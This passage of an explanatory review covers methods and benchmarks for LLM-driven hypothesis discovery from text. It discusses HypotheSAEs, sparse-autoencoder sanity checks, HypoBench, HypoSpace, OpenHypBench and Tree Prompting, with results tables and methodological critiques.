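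The setup of the comparison somewhat favors HypotheSAEs. When GPT-4o saw only the texts that activated a feature most strongly, its names were too specific, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature about European leaders. The researchers widened the sample until the names were about as general as the planted topics. They also tuned BERTopic's cluster size, but ran NLParam and HypoGeniC mostly with default settings. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o mini to propose rules, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o. HypoGeniC's reward is based on overall accuracy, so it may be too low for a rule about one topic, which gets most of the positive articles wrong.

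### Headlines, reviews and speeches

On real data, each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant at a Bonferroni-corrected threshold in a single regression on held-out texts that included all 20. It also shows how well the 20 together predicted the outcome, measured by AUC for headlines and speeches and by the share of variance explained (R²) for reviews. The last column is the cost of the run on the speeches.

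| Method | Headlines | Yelp reviews | Speeches | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15, 0.69 | 15, 0.76 | 15, 0.70 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1, 0.62 | 12, 0.65 | 10, 0.64 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5, 0.66 | 11, 0.58 | 8, 0.65 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3, 0.65 | 12, 0.78 | 5, 0.68 | 9.6 hours, $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the next best method produced 24. The gap in prediction was much smaller. On speeches, HypoGeniC's predictive score was within 0.03 of HypotheSAEs' with only five significant hypotheses, and on Yelp it predicted slightly better. But its best Yelp hypotheses were like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the star rating. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

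HypotheSAEs is cheap because the number of model calls it makes depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of texts. It learned from 114,000 speech excerpts, while the two slower methods had only 20,000. Skipping the fidelity check and using a single name for each feature cut the cost to $0.15, and 14 of the 20 hypotheses were still significant.

Three computational social scientists, none of them authors, rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 were helpful, 29 were easy to interpret, and 23 were both. BERTopic came second, with 7 of its 11 meeting both criteria. Most of the gap comes from the number of significant hypotheses, since the proportions were closer, at 77% for HypotheSAEs and 64% for BERTopic.

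The autoencoder mainly makes the features easier to name. When Movva and colleagues skipped it and selected numbers directly from the embeddings, average predictive performance fell only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.706, but average fidelity fell from 0.84 to 0.55 and the number of significant hypotheses fell from 45 to 30.

Some of the hypotheses also add to earlier research. A study of speeches in Congress found that "oil companies" is a Democratic phrase, but didn't show what Democrats say about them. HypotheSAEs returned the hypothesis "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". Lists of such phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and this rose to 0.74 with 33 hypotheses from a longer run. On headlines, adding the 15 significant hypotheses to five from an earlier study raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70.

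A significant hypothesis can still reflect a confounder. The strongest predictor of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", but ExperiGen later traced its use to which party held the majority. The next two predictors, mentions of Senate committee hearings and details about scheduling votes, may have the same cause. Testing on HypotheSAEs' held-out speeches couldn't detect this because they came from the same Congress. However, the second step can use any statistical model, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses this to select features while controlling for variables that the researcher names.

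### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders had disappointing results elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than ones using the language model's internal values directly. Wu and colleagues found that plain prompts worked better than autoencoders both for detecting a concept and for making a model write about one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving autoencoders lower priority.

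In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that these results concern only tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance and so has many other ways to look for it. An autoencoder is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because it supplies a list to choose from. The concept can be a familiar one, since a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does less harm in this setting. Once the feature has a name, an executor can label the texts directly, and a test on those labels will show whether the name predicts anything.

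This distinction explains the failures they discuss, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are the best way to find unknown concepts. Language models can also propose them after reading examples. The results above favor autoencoders when there are many texts and many separate patterns to find. But when Kempf and colleagues compared model outputs, hypotheses written directly by a language model were about as accurate as those from an autoencoder.

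### Testing ten thousand features

HypotheSAEs learns its features from the dataset, and the paper suggests that 14,000 headlines may have been too few to train a larger autoencoder. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, proposes a method for datasets of only a few hundred texts, which uses an autoencoder already trained on a language model's internal activity. In one of his examples, economists give some survey participants a piece of information and then ask everyone an open question. The method converts each answer into a list of about 10,000 ones and zeros that record which features it activates. It then tests, for each feature, whether the informed group's answers activate it more or less often than the other answers do.

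With 10,000 tests, the Bonferroni correction would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.000005, which few real differences would pass in a small sample. Carlson instead limits the probability of k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k. With k = 10 and a limit of 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that ten or more findings are false. The procedure dates from 2007, and Carlson proves that it still works in large samples when there are far more tests than texts.

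A language model names only the features that pass, so the guarantee applies to the features and not to their names. A real difference could still get the wrong description. To check for this, the method scores each name on held-out texts. HypotheSAEs tests the names themselves, which is more direct, but only the 20 that its regression selected.

### Are trained autoencoders better than random ones?

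Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether autoencoders find real features. They created artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. When every feature was equally common, three types recovered almost none, even though they rebuilt the data fairly well. The fourth, TopK, which HypotheSAEs uses, recovered 99.9%. But when some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

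They then trained autoencoders on the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and limited what some of them could learn. In one version, each feature's direction, which is what it adds to the rebuilt input, had to stay close to a random starting direction. GPT-4o mini described each feature and used the description to predict which texts would activate it, much as in HypotheSAEs' fidelity check. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for this version and 90% for the normal autoencoder. The two were about equally good at picking out known concepts and at changing specific facts in Gemma's answers.

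But the "close to random" directions could still change a lot during training. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start. Versions with a fully random component did worse. With completely fixed directions, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 85% for a normal one. When the patterns that activate each feature were random, only about 30% of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

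The argument by Peng and colleagues that a test on labeled texts can catch unreliable features partly answers this criticism. HypotheSAEs doesn't need features that the language model really uses, because even a nearly random feature is good enough if it leads to a name that predicts held-out labels. It is still unclear whether training the autoencoder matters for this purpose, because Movva and colleagues compared it with using no autoencoder, not with a partly random one. Running HypotheSAEs with a partly random autoencoder and counting the significant hypotheses would answer the question.

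If the autoencoder never learns a feature for a rare concept, the regression can't select it and GPT-4o can't name it. Held-out tests don't fix this, because every hypothesis on the final list could pass even if the most important one is missing.

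## HypoBench: whether the rules behind the data are found

HypoBench, the benchmark that supplied five of ExperiGen's tasks, can show whether a method has missed an important hypothesis, because the labels in most of its datasets follow a planted rule. Liu and colleagues published it in April 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It has 194 datasets in twelve domains, mostly variants of a few synthetic tasks.

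Seven domains use real data. Six cover hotel reviews, headlines, tweets, AI-written stories, persuasive texts and posts about stress. The seventh is new, and its task is to predict whether an abstract comes from one of the most cited or one of the least cited papers from its venue and year. The tasks in the other five domains are to predict a person's vote, a personality type, a college admission, the color of a customer's shoes, and the hours of sunlight at a marine site.

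### Planting the rules

In these datasets, the label y is a function f of some hidden features z, and the text x contains the features without listing them. The proposer is given only x and y. It has to identify features in the text, such as worry about the climate, and infer how they affect the label.

For votes and personality types, a language model wrote templates with blanks and phrases to fill them, and a program produced every combination. A logistic model with random weights then labeled the texts. It gives class c the probability

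exp(β_c·z + α_c) / Σₖ exp(βₖ·z + αₖ),

where z has a 1 for each phrase that appears in the text and a 0 for each phrase that doesn't. The weights β lie between −5 and 5, and the intercepts α between −1 and 1. Suppose "worries about the climate" has a weight of 3 for "Democratic" and −1 for "Republican", and the intercepts are zero. A text with only this phrase is Democratic with probability e³/(e³ + e⁻¹), or 98%. A script turns the weights into sentences saying which label each phrase makes likely or unlikely, and these sentences are the answer key.

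Small decision trees with random splits label the admission and shoe datasets. One tree admits students with an A in math and at least one publication, and first-generation students with a B+.

Liu and colleagues can make a rule harder to find in five ways.

| Control | Range |
|---|---|
| Features that affect the label | 1 to 20 |
| Depth of the decision tree, or how many conditions a rule can combine | 1 to 4 |
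| Labels flipped at random | 0% to 30% |
| Distractors, which are features with no effect on the label | 0 to 10 |
| Wording | features stated outright, or only implied by the text |

In a subtly worded text, a voter might say that criticism of a conservative Supreme Court decision surprised them and that they are rethinking their support for gun rights. The plain version would name the party the voter endorses.

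### The discovery score

The benchmark measures how well a method recovers the rules behind the data with the hypothesis discovery rate, HDR = FDR × RC. The feature discovery rate, FDR, is the share of true features that the proposed hypotheses mention. Relationship correctness, RC, is the average rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the hypotheses describe the effects of the features they found. If a method finds three of five features and the ratings for those three average 0.8, its HDR is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This equals the average rating over all five features, with a zero for each missed one.

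GPT-4o first judges whether a true and a proposed hypothesis share any input variable. It then rates how well the proposed relation matches the true one, in steps of 0.25 (so the 0.8 above is approximate). If the true rule requires an A in math and two publications, "students with an A in math get in" earns 0.5. "Students with an F in math get in" earns 0 when the true rule rewards an A.

The first step is lenient, because a hypothesis that gets the direction of an effect backwards still counts as finding the feature. HDR also subtracts nothing for false hypotheses, so a longer list is more likely to include a true one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in the revised version, which also compares GPT-4o's judgments with people's. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.71 for matching features and 0.64 for rating relations. This agreement is high enough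 to trust large differences in HDR but not small ones.

### Most features found, most relations wrong

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B. Each row of the table gives the range over the four models, averaged over all the synthetic settings. One-step prompting shows examples to the model and asks for hypotheses once. Iterative refinement then revises those hypotheses using the examples they misclassified.

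| Method | FDR | RC | HDR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses written without data | 0.49–0.71 | 0.17–0.29 | 0.14–0.24 | 36–38% |
| One-step prompting | 0.79–0.82 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.29–0.31 | 40–44% |
| Iterative refinement | 0.68–0.82 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.18–0.21 | 35–46% |
| HypoGeniC | 0.93–0.98 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.41–0.46 | 47–50% |

HypoGeniC, which keeps a scored list of hypotheses and replaces the weak ones, found nearly every feature but described fewer than half of the relations correctly. The features are probably easy to find, because the admission inputs list fields such as grades and publications, and twenty hypotheses can mention all of them.

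The first version's introduction also emphasizes that the best model's HDR drops from 93.8% at base difficulty, with one feature and no noise or distractors, to 38.8% as the tasks get harder. Both scores are DeepSeek's, and the lower one is its score with the deepest trees, not an average across harder settings. GPT-4o mini had an HDR of 75.0% at base difficulty. Noise and distractors had similar effects, lowering DeepSeek's score to 40.0% and 38.3%, and GPT-4o mini's to 36.2% and 41.7%.

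Some scores rose when the rules got harder. From depth 1 to depth 2, Qwen's score rose from 81.3% to 93.8% and Llama's from 87.5% to 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models are good at spotting interactions between two features. But the scores are all multiples of 6.25%, as they would be if each one averaged only four ratings. In that case, Qwen's whole gain could come from two steps on the judge's scale.

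The revised version adds a test of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that read each training set in full and wrote twenty hypotheses. Across eleven synthetic datasets, it had an FDR of 0.99 and an HDR of 0.52. It recovered a depth-2 admission rule perfectly but scored 0.45 at depth 3 and 0.25 at depth 4. HypoGeniC with GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, scored 0.30 on the depth-3 dataset but beat o3 on a simple shoe dataset, 0.88 to 0.75. Stronger reasoning and more data helped on some tasks, but o3 had the same trouble with relations.

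### Rules that contradict what a model expects

The models wrote some correct rules without seeing any data. At base difficulty, their HDR without data was above 50% on admissions and shoes, but below 20% on votes and personality types. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' priors fit the first two tasks better. The short list of possible features in those tasks may also have made guessing easier.

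To separate the models' prior beliefs from what they learned from the data, HypoBench reversed the admission rules, so that students with an F in math get in. With at most five features, or trees of depth 1 or 2, HypoGeniC still recovered most of the reversed rules with every model except GPT-4o mini. In the more complex settings, the average HDR fell below 15% for all four models, and Qwen's HDR fell to zero with many distractors. DeepSeek did best on the complex reversed rules, possibly because it reasons at length before answering.

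So labeled examples can override a model's wrong expectation when the true rule is simple. For complex rules, high recovery on the ordinary version probably depends partly on the model already expecting a similar rule.

### Accuracy on real data

The true rules for the seven real domains are unknown, so Liu and colleagues measured accuracy in those domains. The table gives the average accuracy on out-of-domain data, in percent.

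| Method | GPT-4o mini | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules or examples | 61.8 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 65.7 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 66.9 |
| Rules written without data | 62.4 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| HypoGeniC | 71.2 | 77.8 | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Rules from data and papers | 75.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 74.9 |

In the paper's own table, few-shot prompting scored 68.5% averaged over the four models, higher than one-step prompting (67.6%) and iterative refinement (67.5%). This contradicts the claim in the first version of the paper that every method that learns from data beat few-shot prompting. HypoGeniC beat few-shot prompting on average, but not with Llama. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama scored high with few-shot prompting because it had seen some of the test data in training.

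HypoBench also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each task. In domain, it scored 84.7%, against 76.0% for Qwen with rules from data and papers. Out of domain, it fell to 77.3%, while Qwen with its rules scored 78.0%. The fine-tuned model probably learned clues specific to its training source, which a good general rule should avoid.

The in-domain gap of almost nine points is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from real patterns that the written rules missed, and some from quirks of the dataset that a rule shouldn't include. The out-of-domain test for the citation task is also weaker than its name suggests, because the training and test papers come from the same three venues and overlapping periods (2010 to 2016 for training, 2012 to 2022 for testing).

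### Giving one model's rules to another

If a rule's accuracy depended only on its description of the data, any competent model should be about equally accurate when applying it. Liu and colleagues tested this by having each model apply the others' rules. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in percent for rules written from data and papers.

| Rules written by | Applied by GPT-4o mini | Applied by Qwen | Applied by Llama | Applied by DeepSeek |
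|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.3 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen | 64.7 | 78.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama | 66.1 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek | 65.7 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 74.9 |

Every model was most accurate with its own rules. Rules transferred fairly well among Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, with accuracy falling by an average of 3.4 points when a different model applied them. They transferred less well to and from GPT-4o mini. For example, Llama scored 64.5% with GPT-4o mini's rules, below the 66.9% it scored with no rules.

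One likely reason is that the method keeps the rules that score best when the same model applies them, so a vague rule can survive if that model happens to interpret it helpfully. Another model may not interpret it the same way. Part of the 75% to 78% on the diagonal therefore depends on how the model applying the rule interprets it, as well as on the rule itself.

### Why accuracy and recovery can come apart

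Suppose a college admits exactly the applicants with an A in math and at least one publication. Half of the applicants have an A, and four-fifths of those have published. The rule "students with an A in math get in" is wrong only about the A students without publications, so it is right on 90% of applicants. But it contains only one of the two conditions, so its recovery score is 0.5.

Flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers the accuracy of the complete rule, which has a recovery score of 1, to 70%. The incomplete rule's accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. The noise narrows the gap between them from ten points to four, so accuracy favors the complete rule less strongly. This may be part of why noise hurt recovery so much in HypoBench.

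Methods also rank differently by accuracy and by recovery in the benchmark's own results. With Llama, iterative refinement was slightly more accurate on the synthetic data than one-step prompting (45.6% against 44.1%) but recovered less (0.21 against 0.30). In the marine data, sunlight increases with water clarity, especially when there are few clouds. Rules that GPT-4o mini wrote without data had an HDR of 0.625 and a squared error of 0.306 on this task, while iterative refinement had a lower HDR (0.5) but a smaller error (0.214). Liu and colleagues trust the error more in this case because they found it hard to rate how well a hypothesis described the relation.

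A fully recovered rule can also score badly if the model applying it makes mistakes. In the shoe task, for example, Mixtral sometimes ignored the rule about shirts.

### Do the labeled examples shape the hypotheses?

In HypoBench, as in *Literature Meets Data*, HypoGeniC's advantage over rules written without data could come from the examples it reads or only from its filtering. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024), by a different group from the HypoBench team, comes close to separating the two. GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses for each of five tasks, with and without labeled examples in the prompt. The tasks were recognizing genuine hotel reviews, unhealthy comments, funny Reddit posts, chest X-rays that show pneumonia, and questions that make a vision model report objects that aren't in the picture. The table gives the average accuracy across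 the tasks, in percent.

| Method | Best rule, no examples | Best rule, examples | Average rule, no examples | Average rule, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prompting | 68.6 | 68.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.4 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 63.0 |

On these tasks, the examples in the prompt made almost no difference to the quality of the rules, but labels were useful for choosing among hypotheses. In this version of iterative refinement, the method ranks hypotheses on validation data and shows the model the ranking, even when the prompt has no examples. The ranking raised the average rule's score from 62.1% to 66.8%.

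Liu, Yu and He then gave the model examples with the labels swapped. If the model had learned from them, its rules would have done badly on the test data, whose labels were correct. Accuracy mostly changed by less than 3 points, though it fell by about 4.5 on the hotel reviews. In a smaller test, they replaced up to five of six positive reviews with negative ones, then asked the model for a hypothesis about positive reviews and a list of the examples that supported it. Over 50 runs, the model consistently left the mislabeled examples off the list, even when five of the six were mislabeled.

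Nine people compared pairs of hypotheses for the three text tasks and slightly preferred the ones written without examples. That fits the other results, but readers may also prefer familiar ideas, which are what a model produces from its prior knowledge.

The paper's conclusion that the prior is too strong to override applies to tasks like these, where the model already has sensible ideas. HypoBench's reversed admission rules show that simple examples can override a prior, at least when the method keeps testing its hypotheses against the labels. Labeled data also helped a great deal with AI-written stories in *Literature Meets Data*. The paper's HypoGeniC experiments were smaller than HypoBench's, with 50 training examples and a list of five hypotheses, compared with 200 examples and 20 hypotheses.

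### When many hypotheses fit the same data

HypoBench compares each hypothesis with one answer key, even though a different rule might fit the training examples equally well. If the applicants with an A in the sample are the same ones who have a publication, no method can tell from the data which of the two matters. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built tasks for *HypoSpace* in which they could list every hypothesis that fits the observations.

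In one task, the model is shown from above which squares of a grid hold blocks and has to propose how the blocks are stacked. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one to three blocks high, 3³ = 27 arrangements fit the view. In the other tasks, the model has to propose causal networks that explain the effects of disturbing one node at a time, or logical formulas that predict a child's trait from the parents' traits. The answers are formal, so a program can check them without a language model as judge.

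Chen and colleagues usually asked the models for as many hypotheses as there were valid ones. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and recovery is the share of valid hypotheses that the model proposed. On the original block and network tasks, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered at least 95% even at the hardest level. Chen and colleagues then used larger sets.

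| Model | Validity, both tasks | Recovery, 160 networks | Recovery, 125 block arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 57.7% | 79.2% |

Every proposal was correct, but the models missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the valid hypotheses because they repeated earlier proposals. The logical formulas were harder. At the top level, GPT-5's validity was 65.1% and its recovery 48.0%, so its failures there included wrong answers as well as repeated ones.

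Chen and colleagues explain the repetition with a short calculation. If a model proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h), it misses h in N independent draws with probability (1 − p(h))^N. With M valid hypotheses, the expected recovery is

(1/M) Σₕ (1 − (1 − p(h))^N).

Suppose there are 100 valid hypotheses, and a model puts 99% of its probability on ten of them and spreads the rest evenly over the other 90. After 100 draws, it has probably found all ten and one other, for a recovery of 11%. After 1,000 draws, recovery is only about 19%. A model that gave all 100 equal probability would reach 63% after 100 draws.

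The calculation assumes independent draws, but the model can see its earlier proposals. That must have helped, because independent draws would be very unlikely to produce the near-perfect scores on the small sets. The formula therefore explains why the model tends to repeat proposals but doesn't predict its scores.

More sampling didn't solve the problem in practice either. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals for three models on the hard formulas, recovery changed by −1.4, +1.8 and −9.9 points. In another test on formulas, none of the seven models recovered any formula above a certain complexity. When the prompt asked for formulas of a specific complexity, four of the seven recovered at least a few, and Grok-4 recovered 17.2%. But GPT-5's overall recovery fell by 7.7 points because it proposed fewer simple formulas. The procedure also divided the proposals according to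 the true number of valid formulas at each level, which a researcher with real data wouldn't know.

The models' tendency toward simple answers may also partly explain why deep trees are so hard in HypoBench, though the two benchmarks use different models and tasks.

### Planted rules and a model from 2026

The newest model in HypoBench's tests is o3. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes a newer test with planted rules, OpenHypBench, in which every method that needs a language model uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its data are large tables instead of texts, so the results show how well methods find rules, not how well they extract features from prose. Each of the 15 tasks has 53 to 65 visible variables and at least a million rows, and the tasks contain 351 planted mechanisms in total. Each method receives only the table and the outcome to explain.

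A hypothesis has to state the variables, the shape, direction and size of the effect, and the conditions under which it holds. For example, a hypothesis might be that the chance of losing a customer rises by six percentage points once 47 days have passed since their last purchase. The evaluator changes that variable in the simulated world that produced the data and measures the effect on the outcome. The claimed size has to be within 10% of the measured one. This test catches rules that predict the outcome only through a confounder, which measuring held-out accuracy would miss.

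Precision is the share of proposed hypotheses that pass this test, so this benchmark penalizes false hypotheses, which HypoBench's score does not. Recall is the share of planted mechanisms that a method recovers.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 |

After HypAgent, the paper's own system, accepts a hypothesis, it subtracts the variation the hypothesis explains and searches what remains, so that one strong effect doesn't hide weaker ones. Without this step, the number of duplicate hypotheses rose by 68.8%.

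HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. In 119 of them (69%), it had identified a relevant variable but got the shape or size of the effect wrong. This closely matches the HypoBench results, where the models found nearly every feature but misdescribed most of the relations. Rules with a threshold and rules that hold only for one group were among the hardest to recover.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered a third of the mechanisms even without code to test its hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the same family, had proposed the mechanisms. The two models probably tend to propose many of the same causes for an outcome, so recall might be lower for mechanisms from another source.

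## Tree Prompting: decision trees whose branches are prompts

HypoBench's hardest planted rules were deep decision trees, in which a condition matters only for inputs that have already met another one. A method can also learn a tree as its classifier. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) builds trees in which every branch is a prompt to a language model.

### How an algorithm grows a tree

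A decision tree uses yes-or-no tests to send each input down one branch or another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the input its label. CART, a program from 1984, grows the tree from the top. It tries every available test on the training examples, keeps the one that separates the labels best, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one label, no test helps, or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf takes the most common label among its training examples.

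CART uses Gini impurity to measure how well a test separates the labels. The impurity of a group is 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group with label k. A group with a single label scores 0, and an even mix of two labels scores 0.5. Suppose the training data are five positive and five negative film reviews. The test "mentions the acting" is true of three reviews of each kind, so both groups are evenly mixed and the impurity stays at 0.5. The test "recommends the film" is true of four positive reviews and no negative ones, so that group scores 0. The other six reviews, one positive and five negative, score 1 − (1/36 + 25/36) = 0.28. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.17, so CART chooses the second test.

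### Prompts as tests

CART needs a list of tests to choose from, and raw text doesn't come with one. Morris and colleagues make each test from a prompt. A language model with fixed weights reads the prompt and the text, and a function called a verbalizer converts the output to 1 or 0, for example by checking whether "Yes" is more probable than "No" as the next word. Another verbalizer does this with class names, such as "positive" and "negative".

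In the main experiments, each prompt is a random sample of labeled training examples. Morris and colleagues also tried instructions written by people, along with GPT-3.5 paraphrases of them. With either kind, the model can answer every prompt for every training text in advance, and CART then uses the answers as features. They also tried "dynamic" prompts, made by running iPrompt at each node on only the texts that reached it. A dynamic prompt can be fitted to the texts at its node, but each node then requires a full prompt search.

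A tree with D levels can hold up to 2ᴰ − 1 different prompts, but classifying a new text uses at most D of them. With seven levels, a tree can hold up to 127 prompts and classify each text with at most seven calls to the language model.

MR, one of the datasets, is a collection of film-review sentences that includes "the film is flat." A small tree for classifying this review might start with the question "Does the reviewer recommend the film?" If the model gives "No" a higher probability than "Yes", the review follows the "no" branch to a second question, "Does the reviewer praise any part of the film?" If the answer is again "No", the review reaches a leaf where 19 of the 20 training reviews were negative, so the tree labels it negative after two model calls. If the second answer were "Yes", the review would go on to a third question, "Does the praise outweigh the criticism?"

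With few-shot prompts, an input follows the same kind of path through the tree, but the prompts contain labeled examples instead of questions. The prompt at the first node is a list of labeled reviews followed by "the film is flat.", and the branch depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to "positive" or "negative".

### Thirteen datasets in 2023

The 13 datasets cover sentiment, news topics, question types, emotions in tweets and similar tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The prompt ensemble combines the answers to 40 prompts and is the better of two versions Morris and colleagues tried. The tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small trees.

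| Model | Few-shot prompt, 1 call | Prompt ensemble, 40 calls | One tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 45.6 | 62.9 | 66.7 (8.8 calls) | 68.3 (32.6 calls) |
| GPT-J | 69.7 | 80.4 | 82.9 (8.9 calls) | 84.0 (32.3 calls) |
| Llama-2 7B | 73.1 | 81.4 | 84.8 (6.6 calls) | 85.9 (35.4 calls) |

(The paper's running text gives GPT-2 Small 44.3% and 60.5%, which doesn't match its table. The table's averages agree with its individual scores.)

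Most of Tree Prompting's improvement over few-shot prompting comes from using the training labels to choose good prompts and then running many of them, which a prompt ensemble does without a tree. With GPT-J, the ensemble gains 10.7 of the 13.2 points. The tree adds the other 2.5 and cuts the number of calls from 40 to about nine. The few-shot baseline was also erratic. With Llama-2, it scored 55.1% on SUBJ and 60.1% on IMDB, where guessing gives 50%, and these two datasets account for 44% of the tree's total gain.

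Morris and colleagues write that their method beats a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on 5 of 10 tasks. In their table, the tree ensemble wins on five tasks and a single tree on three. Averaged over the ten tasks, fine-tuning scores 81.9% with one call per text, the ensemble 81.2% with about 36 calls, and the single tree 79.3%.

These results reflect the limits of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and could barely follow instructions. By 2025, a small model given a plain prompt scored about 94% on IMDB.

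### What can a person read in these trees?

The accuracies in the table come from trees of few-shot prompts, which Morris and colleagues call challenging to interpret. A person can see which way a text went at each node, but the node is a random sample of examples, with no description of the property that decided the branch. The tree ensemble is even harder to follow because dozens of answers contribute to each label.

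The paper supports the readable variants mostly with example figures. One shows a tree of human-written instructions for sorting tweets by emotion. Its first question is whether the emotion is love, and a later one is about anger. The questions are easy to read, but they only repeat the label names, so the language model alone distinguishes love from joy. Another figure shows a tree for MR with dynamic prompts, which GPT-4 suggested and GPT-J answered. This variant is the closest to a learned written rule, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy.

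An appendix gives a partial estimate of how much performance is lost by using readable prompts. It compares trees built from few-shot prompts with trees built from instructions, both limited to five calls per text. The table shows the AUC of each, using the best few-shot setting for each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-2, few-shot | GPT-2, instructions | GPT-J, few-shot | GPT-J, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
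| Emotions in tweets | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Financial news | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| MR | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

With GPT-2, instructions did better than few-shot examples on all five datasets, but with GPT-J they did worse on four, by up to 0.08. The stronger model could apparently learn something from the examples that the instructions left out. The comparison slightly favors the few-shot trees because it uses their best setting. People wrote these instructions, so the table doesn't show how well a method does when it has to discover its own questions.

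### Trees that write their own questions

Later methods learn the questions themselves. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) describes trees called LLM-symbolic programs, which only prompt a model and branch on its answer. A model reads the examples at a node and writes a rule for sorting them. The algorithm then expands the node that makes the most errors. Most of the finished programs reach an answer within three steps.

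Their best test uses creatures from Palworld, a video game released after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't already know the classes. With GPT-4V writing the rules and Gemini applying them, the programs averaged 95.7%, compared with 84.3% for ProtoTree, an older tree that compares patches of images. When Gemini also wrote the rules, the average was 84.8%, so nearly all of the advantage came from having GPT-4V write them.

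Wang and colleagues then asked people to classify the creatures using the rules. People scored 90.4% with the written rules and 72.7% with ProtoTree's image patches. This tests legibility directly, because a person applying a rule has to get the information from its text. People scored about 5 points lower than the machine with the written rules and 12 points lower with ProtoTree. The human study was small, though, and on one of the seven sets the scores had a spread of 25 points either way.

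*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to venture capital, using profiles of 9,892 startup founders, 9.9% of whom had built very valuable companies. GPT-4o-mini reads the founders' profiles in batches of 250, summarizes what the successful founders share and proposes questions. At each node, the algorithm keeps the question that gives the lowest impurity. Of the founders that the trees picked, 37.3% were successful, compared with 16.2% for GPT-4o with a few examples in its prompt. The trees found 27.1% of the successful founders.

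But the share of picks that succeeded varied widely across 20 test sets, from 19.9% to 51.4%. Investors then edited the trees by hand. This raised the average to 40.8% but lowered the share of successful founders that the trees found to 23.4%, so the paper's combined score barely changed. The companies dated from 2010 to 2016, so the model's training data may have included information about some of them.

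Language models can also write trees with little or no labeled data. *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (2025) prompts a model to write a tree for labeling turns in a conversation, using questions that a non-expert could answer from the utterance. *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (2025) builds a tree from only the names and descriptions of the variables. The model might estimate, for example, that 85% of patients with glucose above 140 have diabetes. The tree is readable, but it reflects the model's prior, which may not match actual patients.

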